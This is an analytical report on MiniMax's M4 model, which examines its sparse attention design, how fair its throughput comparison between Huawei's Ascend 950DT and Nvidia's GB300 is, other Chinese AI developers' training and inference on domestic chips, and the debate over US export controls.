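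Lai and colleagues acknowledge a remaining gap in long-context retrieval. They suggest training for longer with sparse attention, consulting more tokens, or using a richer way to score them. MSA2 implements the last suggestion with its 16 index heads, and its smaller blocks should also help, but it doesn't consult more tokens.

Some changes in MSA2 could also make misses more likely. In MSA, the four groups of heads chose tokens separately, so a layer could consult up to 8,192 different tokens. In MSA2, all heads share one selection of 2,048. M4 also makes that selection using information from two layers earlier, and scores tokens four at a time.

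The way MiniMax trained MSA's index leaves another possible weakness. Ordinary training can't adjust the index directly, because a block is either chosen or not. Lai and colleagues trained the index to predict how much attention the main branch would give each token. After a short warm-up, they compared the index's predictions with the main branch's attention only on the chosen blocks, so the comparison couldn't reveal when the index had overlooked an important block.

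The MSA tests at 128,000 tokens are also an easier case than M4's maximum of one million, because 2,048 tokens are 1.6% of the shorter text and 0.2% of the longer one. M4's benchmark scores show that MSA2 works well enough for a strong model, but not how much better the same model would do with ordinary attention. MiniMax could measure that by training two smaller models, one with MSA2 and one with ordinary attention, and comparing them on texts close to a million tokens long.

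## How fast is M4 on Huawei's chip, and is the comparison with Nvidia fair?

According to *MiniMax M4 출시*, M4 generates 1,589 tokens per second on each Ascend 950DT when serving about 16 users at 100 tokens per second each. MiniMax calls this three times the throughput of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300. That may well be accurate, but the two systems differ in both model and chip. A GB300 would probably run the same model at least twice as fast as a 950DT.

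If M4 is three times as fast, Kimi K3.1 generates about 530 tokens per second on each GB300, enough for five users. MiniMax took the Kimi figures from InferenceX, a benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis's *MiniMax M3.1 Flash Inference Benchmarks* describes the results as coming from public, reproducible runs. MiniMax measured the 950DT figure itself.

### Speed per user and throughput per chip

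An operator can choose how many users to put in each batch. A bigger batch produces more tokens in total, but each step takes longer, so every user waits longer for the next token. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* call the speed one user gets "interactivity" and plot it against throughput per chip. A figure like 1,589 is one point on the resulting curve.

SemiAnalysis has measured a GB300's throughput at two output speeds, using MiniMax's much smaller M2.5 and M2.7 models. The chip processed 10,654 tokens per second when each user received 43 tokens per second, and 7,309 when each user received 62. Delivering text to each user 44% faster reduced the chip's throughput by 31% and raised the estimated cost of a million tokens from $0.06 to $0.09.

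A company that publishes only one data point can choose the speed at which its system compares best. *MiniMax M4 출시* reports that, in the technical report's chart, M4 loses its advantage over DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 on the GB300 at speeds above about 130 tokens per second per user. That is only 30% higher than the speed MiniMax highlighted.

Memory bandwidth probably explains much of this drop. If an operator stores M4's weights in FP4 and spreads them over 64 chips, each chip holds about 21 GB. With 16 users per chip, the batch contains about a thousand users, who together need nearly every expert at each step. Each chip therefore has to read all 21 GB at every step, and only the remaining bandwidth can be used to read the users' caches. The table shows how much data each chip could read in the time available for one token.

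| Speed per user | Time per token | 950DT: total | 950DT: left after weights | GB300: total | GB300: left after weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens/s | 20 ms | 80 GB | 59 GB | 160 GB | 139 GB |
| 100 tokens/s | 10 ms | 40 GB | 19 GB | 80 GB | 59 GB |
| 130 tokens/s | 7.7 ms | 31 GB | 9 GB | 62 GB | 40 GB |
| 180 tokens/s | 5.6 ms | 22 GB | 1 GB | 44 GB | 23 GB |

Raising the speed from 100 to 130 tokens per second halves the capacity the 950DT has left for users and cuts the GB300's by about a third. Using more chips would reduce each chip's share of the weights, but they would spend more time exchanging data.

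The same calculation gives a maximum length for the conversations in MiniMax's test. For each new token in a million-token conversation, M4 reads about 2.2 GB, mostly from the index it uses to find relevant text. For sixteen such users, a 950DT would have to read about 35 GB per step, which is nearly all it can read in 10 milliseconds, and it must also read the weights. In the 64-chip example, the conversations could average at most about 520,000 tokens. The 1,589 figure is unlikely to hold when every user is near M4's maximum context, unless M4 produces several tokens per step.

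MiniMax may also have tested MFlashKV at a different point on the curve. 快科技 reports a median of 14.2 milliseconds per token, which is about 70 tokens per second for each user. At 100 tokens per second, the drives have less time to deliver the data, so SSDs might not preserve 99.3% of the throughput as they did in the tests.

### How much of the gain comes from the model?

The threefold gain is the product of two ratios:

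(M4 on 950DT / Kimi on GB300) = (M4 on 950DT / M4 on GB300) × (M4 on GB300 / Kimi on GB300)

The first ratio on the right compares the chips and the second compares the models. MiniMax's claim gives only their product, which is 3. If the 950DT runs M4 half as fast as a GB300 would, as their memory bandwidths suggest, the second ratio must be 6. In the 64-chip example, the 950DT has about a third as much bandwidth left for users, so the second ratio would be about 9. These are rough estimates, and the second ratio also includes any differences in software and test conditions. But if MiniMax's figure is right, it is mainly evidence of how efficient M4 is.

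SemiAnalysis's comparison of the GB300 with AMD's MI355X is better because both chips ran the same MiniMax models. The GB300 processed 127% more tokens per chip than the MI355X at 43 tokens per second per user, and 133% more at 62. Comparing Huawei and Nvidia this way would require running M4 on a GB300 or Kimi K3.1 on a 950DT.

Kimi K3.1 is a reasonable rival for M4, since Leiphone says the model MiniMax used for comparison is in the 2.8-trillion-parameter class. The gap is smaller for some other models. 东方财富网's *逼近3万亿、榨干两颗国芯* (2026) reports that MiniMax used public data to estimate M4's throughput at two to three times that of other Chinese models on more advanced chips. *Huawei’s Ascend 950DT reportedly matches Nvidia GB300 decode speeds on MiniMax M4* (Downing, 2026) more cautiously describes the result as matching rival models on the GB300.

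### Is the 950DT's compute 13% or 20% of the GB300's?

Both figures are right. Leiphone's 20% compares FP8 speeds, and MiniMax's 13% matches the FP4 speeds. The percentage is lower in FP4 because switching from FP8 doubles the speed of Huawei's chip but triples the speed of Nvidia's.

Nvidia also advertises higher peaks for "sparse" calculations, in which half of the weights are zero. Using those peaks would give 10% in both formats, so MiniMax's 13% almost certainly comes from ordinary FP4 speeds.

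Neither percentage predicts decoding speed well. M4 needs about 132 billion operations per token for its active weights, so generating 1,589 tokens takes 210 trillion operations. That is 21% of what a 950DT can do in a second in FP8, and 4% for a GB300. Attention would add about a quarter more operations in a conversation of 200,000 tokens, but both chips would still have plenty of unused arithmetic capacity.

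*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, compares chips for inference by their memory and the links between chips as well as their arithmetic speed.

MiniMax mentions the 13% in the same sentence as the threefold gain. Decode doesn't need most of the GB300's arithmetic capacity, so dividing the gain by the 13%, which gives the 950DT a 23-fold advantage per unit of compute, is misleading. Dividing by relative memory bandwidth instead gives a factor of six, which still includes the effect of the difference between the models.

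### Test conditions that could change the result

**Input length.** InferenceX includes two very different kinds of test. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* lists results for single requests with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced a test with long coding sessions and a context of one million tokens. If MiniMax tested M4 on short requests but took Kimi's figures from AgentX, the GB300 would have been running a much heavier workload than Huawei's chip.

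The choice of test also affects how much M4's memory-saving design can help. After 9,000 tokens, a user's KV cache in M4 is only about 0.16 GB, so moving it to SSDs would save very little HBM. The design should help much more in long sessions.

The 1,589 figure covers only decode, but a user also waits for prefill, when the model reads the input. In AgentX, more than 95% of the input is already in the KV cache from earlier requests, but reading the rest can still take more chip time than writing the answer.

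Suppose an agent sends M4 a history of 200,000 tokens, 95% of which is in the cache, and gets a 1,000-token answer. M4 has to prefill the other 10,000 tokens. At half its peak FP8 speed, one 950DT would take about 2.6 seconds to prefill them. Generating the answer would take another 0.6 seconds of chip time. A GB300 would be five times as fast at prefill because its arithmetic is faster. If it were also twice as fast at decode, the whole request would take about a quarter as much chip time as on the 950DT.

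Operators often use separate groups of chips for prefill and decode, so throughput per chip depends on **which chips are counted**. If a system used one prefill chip for every decode chip, counting all the chips would give half the throughput per chip that counting only the decode chips would. The comparison is fair only if MiniMax and SemiAnalysis counted chips the same way.

**Number format.** If the weights were in FP8 instead of FP4, each of the 64 chips in the earlier example would have to read 43 GB per step. A 950DT can't read that much in 10 milliseconds, so the chips couldn't reach 100 tokens per second per user if each step produced one token.

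In **speculative decoding**, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one step. When several guesses are right, the user gets several tokens for one reading of the weights. If each step produced 2.5 tokens on average, a system could take 25 milliseconds per step and still deliver 100 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis lists results with and without speculative decoding separately, because mixing them could make one chip look much faster than another.

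**Software.** MiniMax designed M4 and its software around the chips it uses, whereas the InferenceX result for Kimi depends on how well engineers had tuned that model for the GB300 at the time. *vLLM 深度优化 Kimi K3 推理* (杨, 2026) reports that in October, Nvidia engineers made Kimi K3 generate tokens 1.5 to 2 times as fast on the same GB300 chips. They cut the time per layer from 130 to 69 microseconds, partly by combining 23 kernels into 13.

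The tests ran up to 64 requests at once on 8 or 16 chips, a range that covers the five users per chip implied by MiniMax's comparison. If MiniMax used Kimi figures from before this improvement, and Kimi K3.1 gained as much from it as K3 did, M4's lead would shrink from three times to between 1.5 and 2 times. If MiniMax used newer figures, the three-times lead already accounts for the improvement.

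Software alone can make a difference as large as M4's claimed lead. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that the company's optimisation system served DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at three times the peak throughput of the standard vLLM engine on the same Nvidia B200 chips, though this is also a vendor's own result. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) found in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that, after DeepSeek V4's release, its performance improved 100-fold within 26 days.

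In an article published in June, Shan and colleagues also analysed how the 950DT ran inference, so at least some of these chips were in use well before Huawei's planned release at the end of the year. Engineers have therefore had longer to improve its software than the release date suggests.

Throughput per chip doesn't account for the cost of the SSDs that hold M4's cache or the servers around the chips. The drives probably add little to the cost. Sixteen conversations of a million tokens each would need about 280 GB, which costs $350 at the price 快科技 gives, although an operator would also need space for inactive sessions. The servers and network of a large supernode could cost far more.

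### Speed in use and API prices

The news site 爱范儿 got about 120 tokens per second from M4 in MiniMax's coding product (*新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？*, 2026). In another of its tests, M4 built an interactive model of a stadium in an hour and a half, while another Chinese AI model of similar size took three and a half hours. These results suggest that MiniMax's service is fast, but the article doesn't say which chips ran either AI model.

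The time a task takes also depends on how many tokens the model writes, which throughput figures don't measure. Leiphone reports that MiniMax trained M4 to use fewer reasoning tokens and fewer rounds of interaction, which cut total output by about 20% in one coding experiment. At the same number of tokens per second, that would let a chip complete about 25% more tasks.

M4's API prices are only weak evidence of what it costs to run. Per million tokens, MiniMax charges $0.05 for cache reads, $0.80 for new input and $3.10 for output, according to 东方财富网. The agent's request with 200,000 tokens of history would cost about two cents. By the estimates above, it would take 3.3 seconds of 950DT time, so MiniMax would earn about $23 per chip-hour if it kept the chip busy with such requests.

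SemiAnalysis estimates that owning the accelerators it tracks costs very large buyers between $0.68 and $3.61 per chip-hour. If a 950DT costs about as much, MiniMax could cover the cost of the chips at its current prices even if its real throughput were several times lower than it reports. It could also be selling M4 below cost to attract customers, or serving many of them from Nvidia chips. The low price is consistent with all of these possibilities.

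### Power, the M890 and outside tests

MiniMax's headline comparison counts only chips, but a direct measure of cost would include electricity. SemiAnalysis reports tokens per second per megawatt for the chips in InferenceX, where the GB300 leads AMD's older MI300X by 3.2 to 5.4 times across three points on the curve. A GB300 processor can draw up to about 1,400 watts. If the 950DT ran the same model half as fast as a GB300 drawing that much, it would have to use no more than about 700 watts to produce as many tokens per unit of electricity.

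MiniMax has not published any speeds for M4 on T-Head's M890.

SemiAnalysis already runs MiniMax's smaller M3.1 Flash through InferenceX, so it could add M4 on the GB300 fairly quickly once MiniMax releases the weights. It could then measure the effects of the chip and the model separately. Reproducing the 950DT result will be harder because it also requires a large group of Huawei's chips and the Ascend kernels.

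## Which other Chinese AI developers have moved to domestic chips?

Meituan and China Telecom have gone furthest, by pre-training large models on Chinese accelerators. ByteDance has pre-trained a smaller model series on them. Running finished models on Chinese chips is much more common than pre-training on them. DeepSeek, for example, serves many of its customers from Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. Zhidx's *国芯训国模，真交卷了* (2026) reports that many Chinese teams have adapted models to run on domestic chips, but only a handful have pre-trained a main model with hundreds of billions of parameters on domestic chips and software.

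### Meituan's LongCat-2.0

Meituan, best known for food delivery, released LongCat-2.0 on 30 June 2026. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, with about 48 billion active per token. It was the largest Chinese model trained on domestic chips at the time, according to Shen (2026) in *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips*. Developers had already been using it under the name Owl Alpha without knowing who made it, Levi Li (2026) reported in the Digitimes article *Meituan open-sources LongCat-2.0 as China's domestic AI stack gains momentum*.

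Meituan writes in the *LongCat-2.0* model card that it did the full training run and large-scale deployment on "AI ASIC superpods", or supernodes of specialised AI chips. 王 reports in *美团开源万亿参数大模型 LongCat-2.0，五万卡国产算力全流程训练* that the cluster has more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators and that Meituan began adapting its work to domestic hardware in 2023.

Meituan's figures for LongCat-2.0 are consistent with each other. The model card lists more than 35 trillion training tokens and "millions of accelerator-days". *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026) reports a steady rate of over one trillion tokens a day. At one trillion a day, training on 35 trillion tokens would take 35 days. With 50,000 accelerators, that is 1.75 million accelerator-days, and any slower periods would have added to the total.

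LongCat-2.0's pre-training took about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations, compared with about 1.2 × 10²⁵ for M4 by the same method. A Chinese cluster had therefore handled a pre-training job of roughly M4's size months before M4 appeared.

It needed a lot of chips to do so. A trillion tokens a day works out at 67 trillion operations per second per accelerator, leaving out attention. The same calculation gives about 340 trillion for DeepSeek's V3 on Nvidia's H800, based on figures DeepSeek published in 2024, although V3 gained speed by using FP8 for much of its arithmetic. The software company remio similarly writes on its blog that Chinese clusters use less of their peak speed in training than Nvidia's H100s do, and that adding chips can only partly compensate.

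Meituan doesn't name the chipmaker, but it is probably Huawei. 杨 reports that Meituan's engineers had to handle errors in HCCL, Huawei's software for communication between chips. i-scoop's *LongCat 2.0 by Meituan pushes trillion parameter models onto Chinese chips* describes supernodes of up to 48 machines and less memory per chip than the H800's 80 gigabytes. Huawei's Ascend 910C supernode has 48 machines, and each 910C combines two processors with 64 gigabytes each. Meituan probably used 910Cs and may have counted each processor as a separate accelerator.

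杨 reports that the run had hardware faults, communication errors, memory shortages and unstable numerical values. Meituan wrote software that recovered from faults automatically and could add or remove chips during the run, which cut the daily failure rate by more than 70%. It also wrote deterministic kernels, which always give exactly the same output for the same input, so engineers could compare results bit by bit and tell a faulty chip from ordinary differences in rounding. Meituan writes that it recovered from faults without ever having to return to an earlier saved copy of the model.

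LongCat-2.0's sparse attention resembles M4's in some ways. It favours tokens stored next to each other in memory, which are faster to read, and two consecutive layers share one selection of tokens. Meituan and MiniMax both seem to have found that reading scattered pieces of the cache wastes much of the chip's memory bandwidth.

### How China Telecom fitted a model to the Ascend 910C

China Telecom has published the most detailed account of a migration. The state-owned phone company pre-trained a model with 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active per token, on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips and released it as Xing4.1-Preview. It used MindSpore, Huawei's counterpart to PyTorch. *TeleChat to Xing4* (China Telecom's Xingchen AGI Lab, 2026) explains which parts of a standard design ran badly on this hardware and what the team did about them. QbitAI's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026)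 likens the document to construction drawings that other teams can build from.

Fewer, wider layers suit the 910C because its vector units and memory bandwidth are weak compared with its matrix units. Every layer includes work besides matrix multiplication, such as normalising numbers, choosing experts and moving data. More layers mean more of this work, during which the matrix units can sit idle.

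China Telecom's first design had 60 layers and used six experts of width 1,536 for each token. The final design has 45 layers and uses eight experts of width 2,048. The two designs have almost the same number of total expert weights, but the final one requires about a third more expert arithmetic per token. Training throughput still rose by about 10%, because the 910C does this kind of arithmetic well. China Telecom writes that the change preserved the model's quality, but it gives no scores comparing the two designs.

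**No pipeline.** One chip can't hold everything needed to train a model of this size. A common solution is pipeline parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next group. Some groups have nothing to do while the pipeline fills and empties. With p groups and m small batches, the idle share of the time is

(p − 1) / (m + p − 1),

which is 27% for the four groups and eight batches in China Telecom's example.

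The team removed the pipeline and spread each layer's weights over chips in the same supernode. The chips collect a layer's full weights from one another just before computing it, then discard them. This requires far more communication, but nearly all of it stays on the supernode's fast internal links. On a test cluster of 1,024 chips, the time for one training step fell from 36.4 to 31.8 seconds, a 14% gain in throughput, although the figure in the paper's abstract is 16.1%.

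Like MiniMax, China Telecom updated the weights with the Muon algorithm, which needs a whole weight matrix at once. Every chip that held a piece of a matrix initially reassembled the whole matrix and repeated the same calculation. The team then assigned each matrix to a single chip, which cut the step to 28.9 seconds.

The model uses DeepSeek's sparse attention, which has an index much like M4's index branch. In one layer of a run on texts of 256,000 tokens, running and training this index took 52% of the computing time in the forward pass, while the attention itself took 12%. Normally, the chips would keep the index's intermediate results until the main model's backward pass had finished. China Telecom instead calculated the index's gradients earlier, one layer at a time, and the training step fell from 28.9 to 24.5 seconds.

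This was the biggest single gain in the tests. It is somewhat relevant to M4 because MiniMax's published kernel speeds exclude the index, which may be the most computationally demanding part of sparse attention to train on an Ascend chip.

Some delays came from the conventional processors that send work to the accelerators. When background software held up one of these processors, many other chips had to wait. China Telecom reserved processor cores for training and moved other software elsewhere, which raised throughput by 1–2% on 512 accelerators and by 5–10% on 8,192. A developer that tests a Chinese chip only on a small cluster could easily miss a problem like this.

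Some of China Telecom's other figures are less reliable. A 4.68-fold gain in prefill throughput was estimated with Huawei's simulation software, and the team warns that a real service may gain less.

It's also unclear whether all of the training ran on Chinese chips. 谭 (2026), in *中国电信Xing4.1-Preview*, describes the chips, framework and training as fully domestic, and Chi and Xu cite media reports making the same claim. China Telecom's paper makes that claim explicitly for a smaller, 29-billion-parameter model. For the 285-billion-parameter model, it names the hardware used in pre-training but not in reinforcement learning (RL), where rollouts and weight updates ran on separate groups of chips.

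There is some public evidence that the cluster exists. Chi and Xu report that China Telecom livestreamed its training system for three days in late November, showing the status of more than 8,000 Ascend chips. Huawei also confirmed that 8,192 of its processors were used, in a statement carried by Yicai's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026).

The resulting model is competitive for its size. QbitAI reports that the model came third in both the agent and coding rankings of SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, in November. China Telecom says it is now training models with over a trillion parameters on Ascend.

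### ByteDance, Alibaba and some smaller training runs

ByteDance has confirmed that it pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on domestic chips, according to Yicai's *字节跳动回应国产芯片采用进度* (2026). It hasn't said which chips or how many. The Seed-OSS models have 36 billion parameters, and ByteDance reported 12 trillion training tokens, so pre-training each one took about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a fifth of the estimate for M4.

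ByteDance describes this as preparation for larger runs on the next generation of Chinese chips. Zhu Wenjia, a manager in its Seed research division, said domestic computing power may provide crucial support for future large-scale training, according to 东方财富网's *字节Seed* (2026). That wording suggests the company's main models still depend on other hardware.

ByteDance released Seed-OSS in August 2025 but did not confirm which chips it had used until December 2026. A Chinese developer may therefore pre-train on domestic hardware without announcing it, which slightly weakens the inference, from MiniMax's silence, that it used Nvidia chips for M4.

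Alibaba has started training its next Qwen model on chips from its subsidiary T-Head, according to the technology column 硬件小课堂 (2026) in *国产大模型配国产芯片，会不会成未来AI发展主流？*. A Yicai headline from 19 November makes the same claim. Neither gives the number of chips or their share of the training.

Several developers reported smaller projects earlier:

- Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Huawei hardware with MindSpore. Its much larger GLM language models run on several Chinese chips, but that concerns inference.
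- iFlytek, which has been under US trade restrictions since 2019, said in January 2025 that it had trained its Spark X1 reasoning model entirely on domestic computing power.
- Baidu reported in September 2025 that it had trained its Qianfan-VL models, which read images and text, on about 5,000 of its own Kunlun P800 chips.

In a March 2025 paper on Ling-Plus, a model with 290 billion parameters, Ant Group labelled its accelerators A to E and listed their speed and memory, but did not name their suppliers. Ant estimated that using lower-specification chips reduced the cost of training on a trillion tokens from 6.35 million yuan to 5.08 million. Bloomberg reported that Ant's chips included some from Alibaba and Huawei.

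### DeepSeek's failed training run

DeepSeek tried and failed to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025, the Financial Times reported that August, citing unnamed sources. Chinese officials had encouraged the company to use the chips for R2, the planned successor to its R1 reasoning model. Huawei sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's office, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run. It postponed the model and returned to Nvidia chips for training, while continuing to work with Huawei on inference. People in the industry told the newspaper that Chinese chips had poor stability, slow chip-to-chip links and weaker software.

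Meituan and China Telecom later worked on much the same problems. Their results suggest that a developer can overcome them with enough time and a model designed for the chip. But Meituan had spent years on domestic hardware by then, and China Telecom had already trained several generations of models with Huawei's software. A company moving its next flagship to Ascend for the first time is in a position more like DeepSeek's. Companies also tend to keep failures private, so the public record probably makes the move look easier than it is.

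### DeepSeek's service on the Ascend 950DT

DeepSeek has had more success with inference. On 20 October 2026 it released DeepInfer, the software that runs its own service, with support for both Nvidia and Ascend chips (Ifeng Tech, *DeepSeek开源推理框架DeepInfer，兼容英伟达与昇腾，为V4.1 Flash提供高吞吐低延迟服务*, 2026). On 1 December it added the production code for Ascend. Someone close to DeepSeek told Ifeng Tech that working with Chinese chipmakers was one of the company's priorities for the year (*DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉*, 2026).

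DeepSeek also published figures from its V4.1 Flash service on the 950DT, the chip MiniMax uses for M4. The table is based on Ifeng Tech's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026).

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Average input | 98,440 tokens |
| Share of input already in the cache | 97.2% |
| Median time to first token | 277 milliseconds |
| Output speed per stream | 137.9 tokens/s |
| Prefill per chip at full load, new tokens only | 26,030 tokens/s |
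| Prefill per chip at full load, including cached tokens | 929,600 tokens/s |
| Revenue per chip-hour at off-peak prices | 117.9 yuan (about $17.60) |

TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that these figures describe two hours of real traffic, and DeepSeek chose which two hours to publish.

The wait for the first token is short largely because of the cache. With 97.2% of the input already cached, an average request has only about 2,800 new tokens to process. At the rate in the table, one chip could process those in about 0.1 seconds. Without the cache, it would need 3.8 seconds to process all 98,440 tokens. The 929,600 tokens per second is 26,030 divided by 2.8%, the share of input tokens that were new, so it depends on how often customers resend the same text as well as on the chip's speed.

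The 138 tokens per second in the headline of Ifeng Tech's article is the speed a single user gets, though the headline presents it as the output of one chip. DeepSeek hasn't published total output per chip, so its figures can't be used to check the 1,589 tokens per second that MiniMax reports for M4.

The revenue figure looks high compared with SemiAnalysis's estimates that owning an accelerator costs $0.68 to $3.61 per hour, though those estimates may not fit Huawei's prices. The figure also depends on caching, because DeepSeek charges for cached tokens, at a lower price, even though they need hardly any new computation. Each request would occupy the chip for much longer if the customer always sent new text.

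DeepSeek says its Ascend service is in the "first tier" worldwide for low latency and cost-effectiveness, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*. The published figures include no Nvidia results to support this. Yicai's article on ByteDance cites the brokerage CITIC Securities as saying the performance still trails advanced foreign hardware.

DeepInfer also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and its licence allows free use and modification, so an outside team with access to both chips could now run the same DeepSeek model on each. That would be a fairer test of the chips than MiniMax's comparison of M4 with Kimi K3.1.

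DeepSeek has tuned its lowest-level software closely to the chip. Yicai reports that an attention kernel DeepSeek released on 26 November reached 425 trillion operations per second during prefill, about 98.5% of the hardware's peak. That implies a peak of about 430 trillion, less than half of the 950DT's planned FP8 speed, so the kernel probably used 16-bit numbers. The percentage applies only to this kernel, not to the whole service.

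### Same-day support and FlagOS

Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX immediately confirmed that Meituan's LongCat-2.0 ran on their hardware, according to China Economic Review's *China's Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips* (2026). Such announcements usually don't include how fast the model runs. The model card lists different serving software for GPUs and for NPUs (a common name for Chinese AI accelerators), so someone still has to maintain a separate version.

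FlagOS, the software layer from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is meant to reduce this duplication. Its developers write kernels in Triton, a programming language that hides many of the differences between chips, and a compiler translates the kernels for each make of chip. Other parts of FlagOS divide a model among chips and pass data between them. Chi and Xu report that FlagOS supports 35 chips from 21 makers. It can adapt a new model to 12 of those chips, about a third, within a day.

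A portable kernel usually runs more slowly than one written for a particular chip, but being able to switch suppliers may be worth the lost speed for a company with modest traffic. DeepSeek and MiniMax serve enough users to justify writing kernels for the 950DT by hand.

### Where the chip budgets are going

TechNode reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are shifting their chip budgets towards domestic suppliers. The amounts are hard to establish. According to remio, ByteDance has reportedly committed $5.6 billion to Ascend chips, and Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered large numbers of them, but remio doesn't name a source.

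Figures for the state-owned phone companies are firmer because they come from public tenders. According to Yicai, China Mobile began a tender on 20 November for 52,160 accelerators in supernodes, about 2.5 times as many as in its first round. China Telecom has sought 5,248 AI servers and related equipment for at most 25.8 billion yuan, which works out to roughly $730,000 per server.

Much of this capacity may go to inference, though spending alone doesn't show how the buyers use the chips. ByteDance and Tencent also imported Nvidia H200s in August, so they appear to be adding Chinese chips without giving up Nvidia's.

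### How M4 compares

M4 is the largest model among these cases, but Chinese chips probably played a smaller part in its training than in LongCat-2.0's. MiniMax's work is closest to DeepSeek's, since both companies have rewritten their inference software for the 950DT. DeepSeek has published figures from real traffic and released its production code. MiniMax has published throughput per chip and released MFlashKV. It also uses mixed chips in RL, which appears to go beyond what DeepSeek has disclosed.

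LongCat-2.0 gives an idea of what it would take to pre-train a model like M4 on Chinese chips. MiniMax says it designed Forge V2.0 for clusters of up to 10,000 accelerators. At the speed per accelerator implied by Meituan's figures, a cluster of that size would need about seven months. The 950DT should be faster than the 910C, especially in FP8, but MiniMax would first have to solve problems like those Meituan and China Telecom describe.

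| Developer | Model | Chinese chip | What the developer did on it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meituan | LongCat-2.0 | Unnamed, probably Ascend 910C | All training, and inference | Meituan |
| China Telecom | Xing4.1-Preview | Ascend 910C | Pre-training; reportedly all training | *TeleChat to Xing4*, 谭 |
| ByteDance | Seed-OSS | Unnamed | Pre-training | Yicai |
| Alibaba | Next Qwen model | T-Head | Training, reportedly under way | 硬件小课堂 |
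| Zhipu | GLM-Image | Huawei Ascend | All training | Zhipu |
| iFlytek | Spark X1 | Domestic hardware | All training | iFlytek |
| Baidu | Qianfan-VL | Kunlun P800 | Training | Baidu |
| Ant Group | Ling-Plus | Reportedly Alibaba and Huawei | Part of training | Ant Group, Bloomberg |
| DeepSeek | R2 | Huawei Ascend | Unsuccessful training attempt | Financial Times |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | Ascend 950DT | Inference for customers | Ifeng Tech |
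| MiniMax | M4 | Ascend 950DT, Zhenwu M890 | Inference, and probably RL rollouts | MiniMax |

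## Does M4 show that the export controls are failing?

M4's launch doesn't show that the export controls are failing. It does support the criticism that they lead Chinese developers to make Huawei's chips more useful. But the controls are mainly meant to limit how much computing power Chinese companies have, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

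### The case that the controls help Huawei

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has repeatedly said that the controls force Nvidia to hand a $50 billion Chinese market to Huawei, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). He was milder when he testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, the day MiniMax launched M4. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he wrote that the United States is best served when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology", and that America should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. That priority would be compatible with some limits on sales to China.

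The market figures fit Huang's argument, though Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling more chips. Nvidia's share of China's data-centre accelerators fell to 34% in the first half of 2026 and Huawei's reached 28%, according to data from the market research firm IDC, reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). 凤凰网 adds that Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China in those six months, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000.

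Losing these sales could also weaken Nvidia's lead in software. Epoch AI explains that Nvidia's software is good partly because leading AI companies push its chips to their limits and expose problems, which Nvidia then fixes. The controls move some of this work to Huawei's chips. Chinese developers are short of compute, so they have a strong incentive to optimise their code for the hardware. What they learn could improve both Huawei's software and its next chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* suggests that China could eventually replace the United States as the centre of the world's AI developer community.

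M4 is a good example of this process, because MiniMax wrote kernels for the 950DT and released its storage software with support for the chip. DeepSeek has done similar work, so Huawei now has at least two demanding customers helping to improve its inference software.

Some Chinese commentators go further. Chi and Xu quote Zhang Xiaorong, the director of a Beijing technology research institute, as saying that Chinese models can now be trained on Chinese chips at scale. Meituan's and China Telecom's models are better evidence for this than M4, since MiniMax probably did most or all of M4's pre-training on Nvidia chips.

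The US controls are only one reason for Nvidia's decline in China. The Chinese government's import approvals and its promotion of domestic chips also contributed (劉, 2026, *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強*). Huawei released the first version of its CANN software in 2018, four years before the first US controls on AI accelerators. The controls probably sped up a domestic effort that would have happened anyway, though nobody can say by how much.

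M4 also can't show whether Huawei will take customers from Nvidia outside China. Huawei is hardly trying to for now. It has shelved the worldwide launch of its AI chips because Chinese demand exceeds what it can supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

### The case that the controls are working

Supporters of the controls point to the same shortage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that it is "virtually impossible" for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia, and that China's shortage will worsen as demand for computing grows. It warns that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would provide more AI computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

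Epoch AI's figures support this warning. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so three million would have more than three times the computing power of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. But the council also claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 wouldn't bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. On Epoch AI's figures, a hundredfold increase on Huawei's 2026 output would take it well past half, so the council must have started from a much lower estimate of what Huawei can make.

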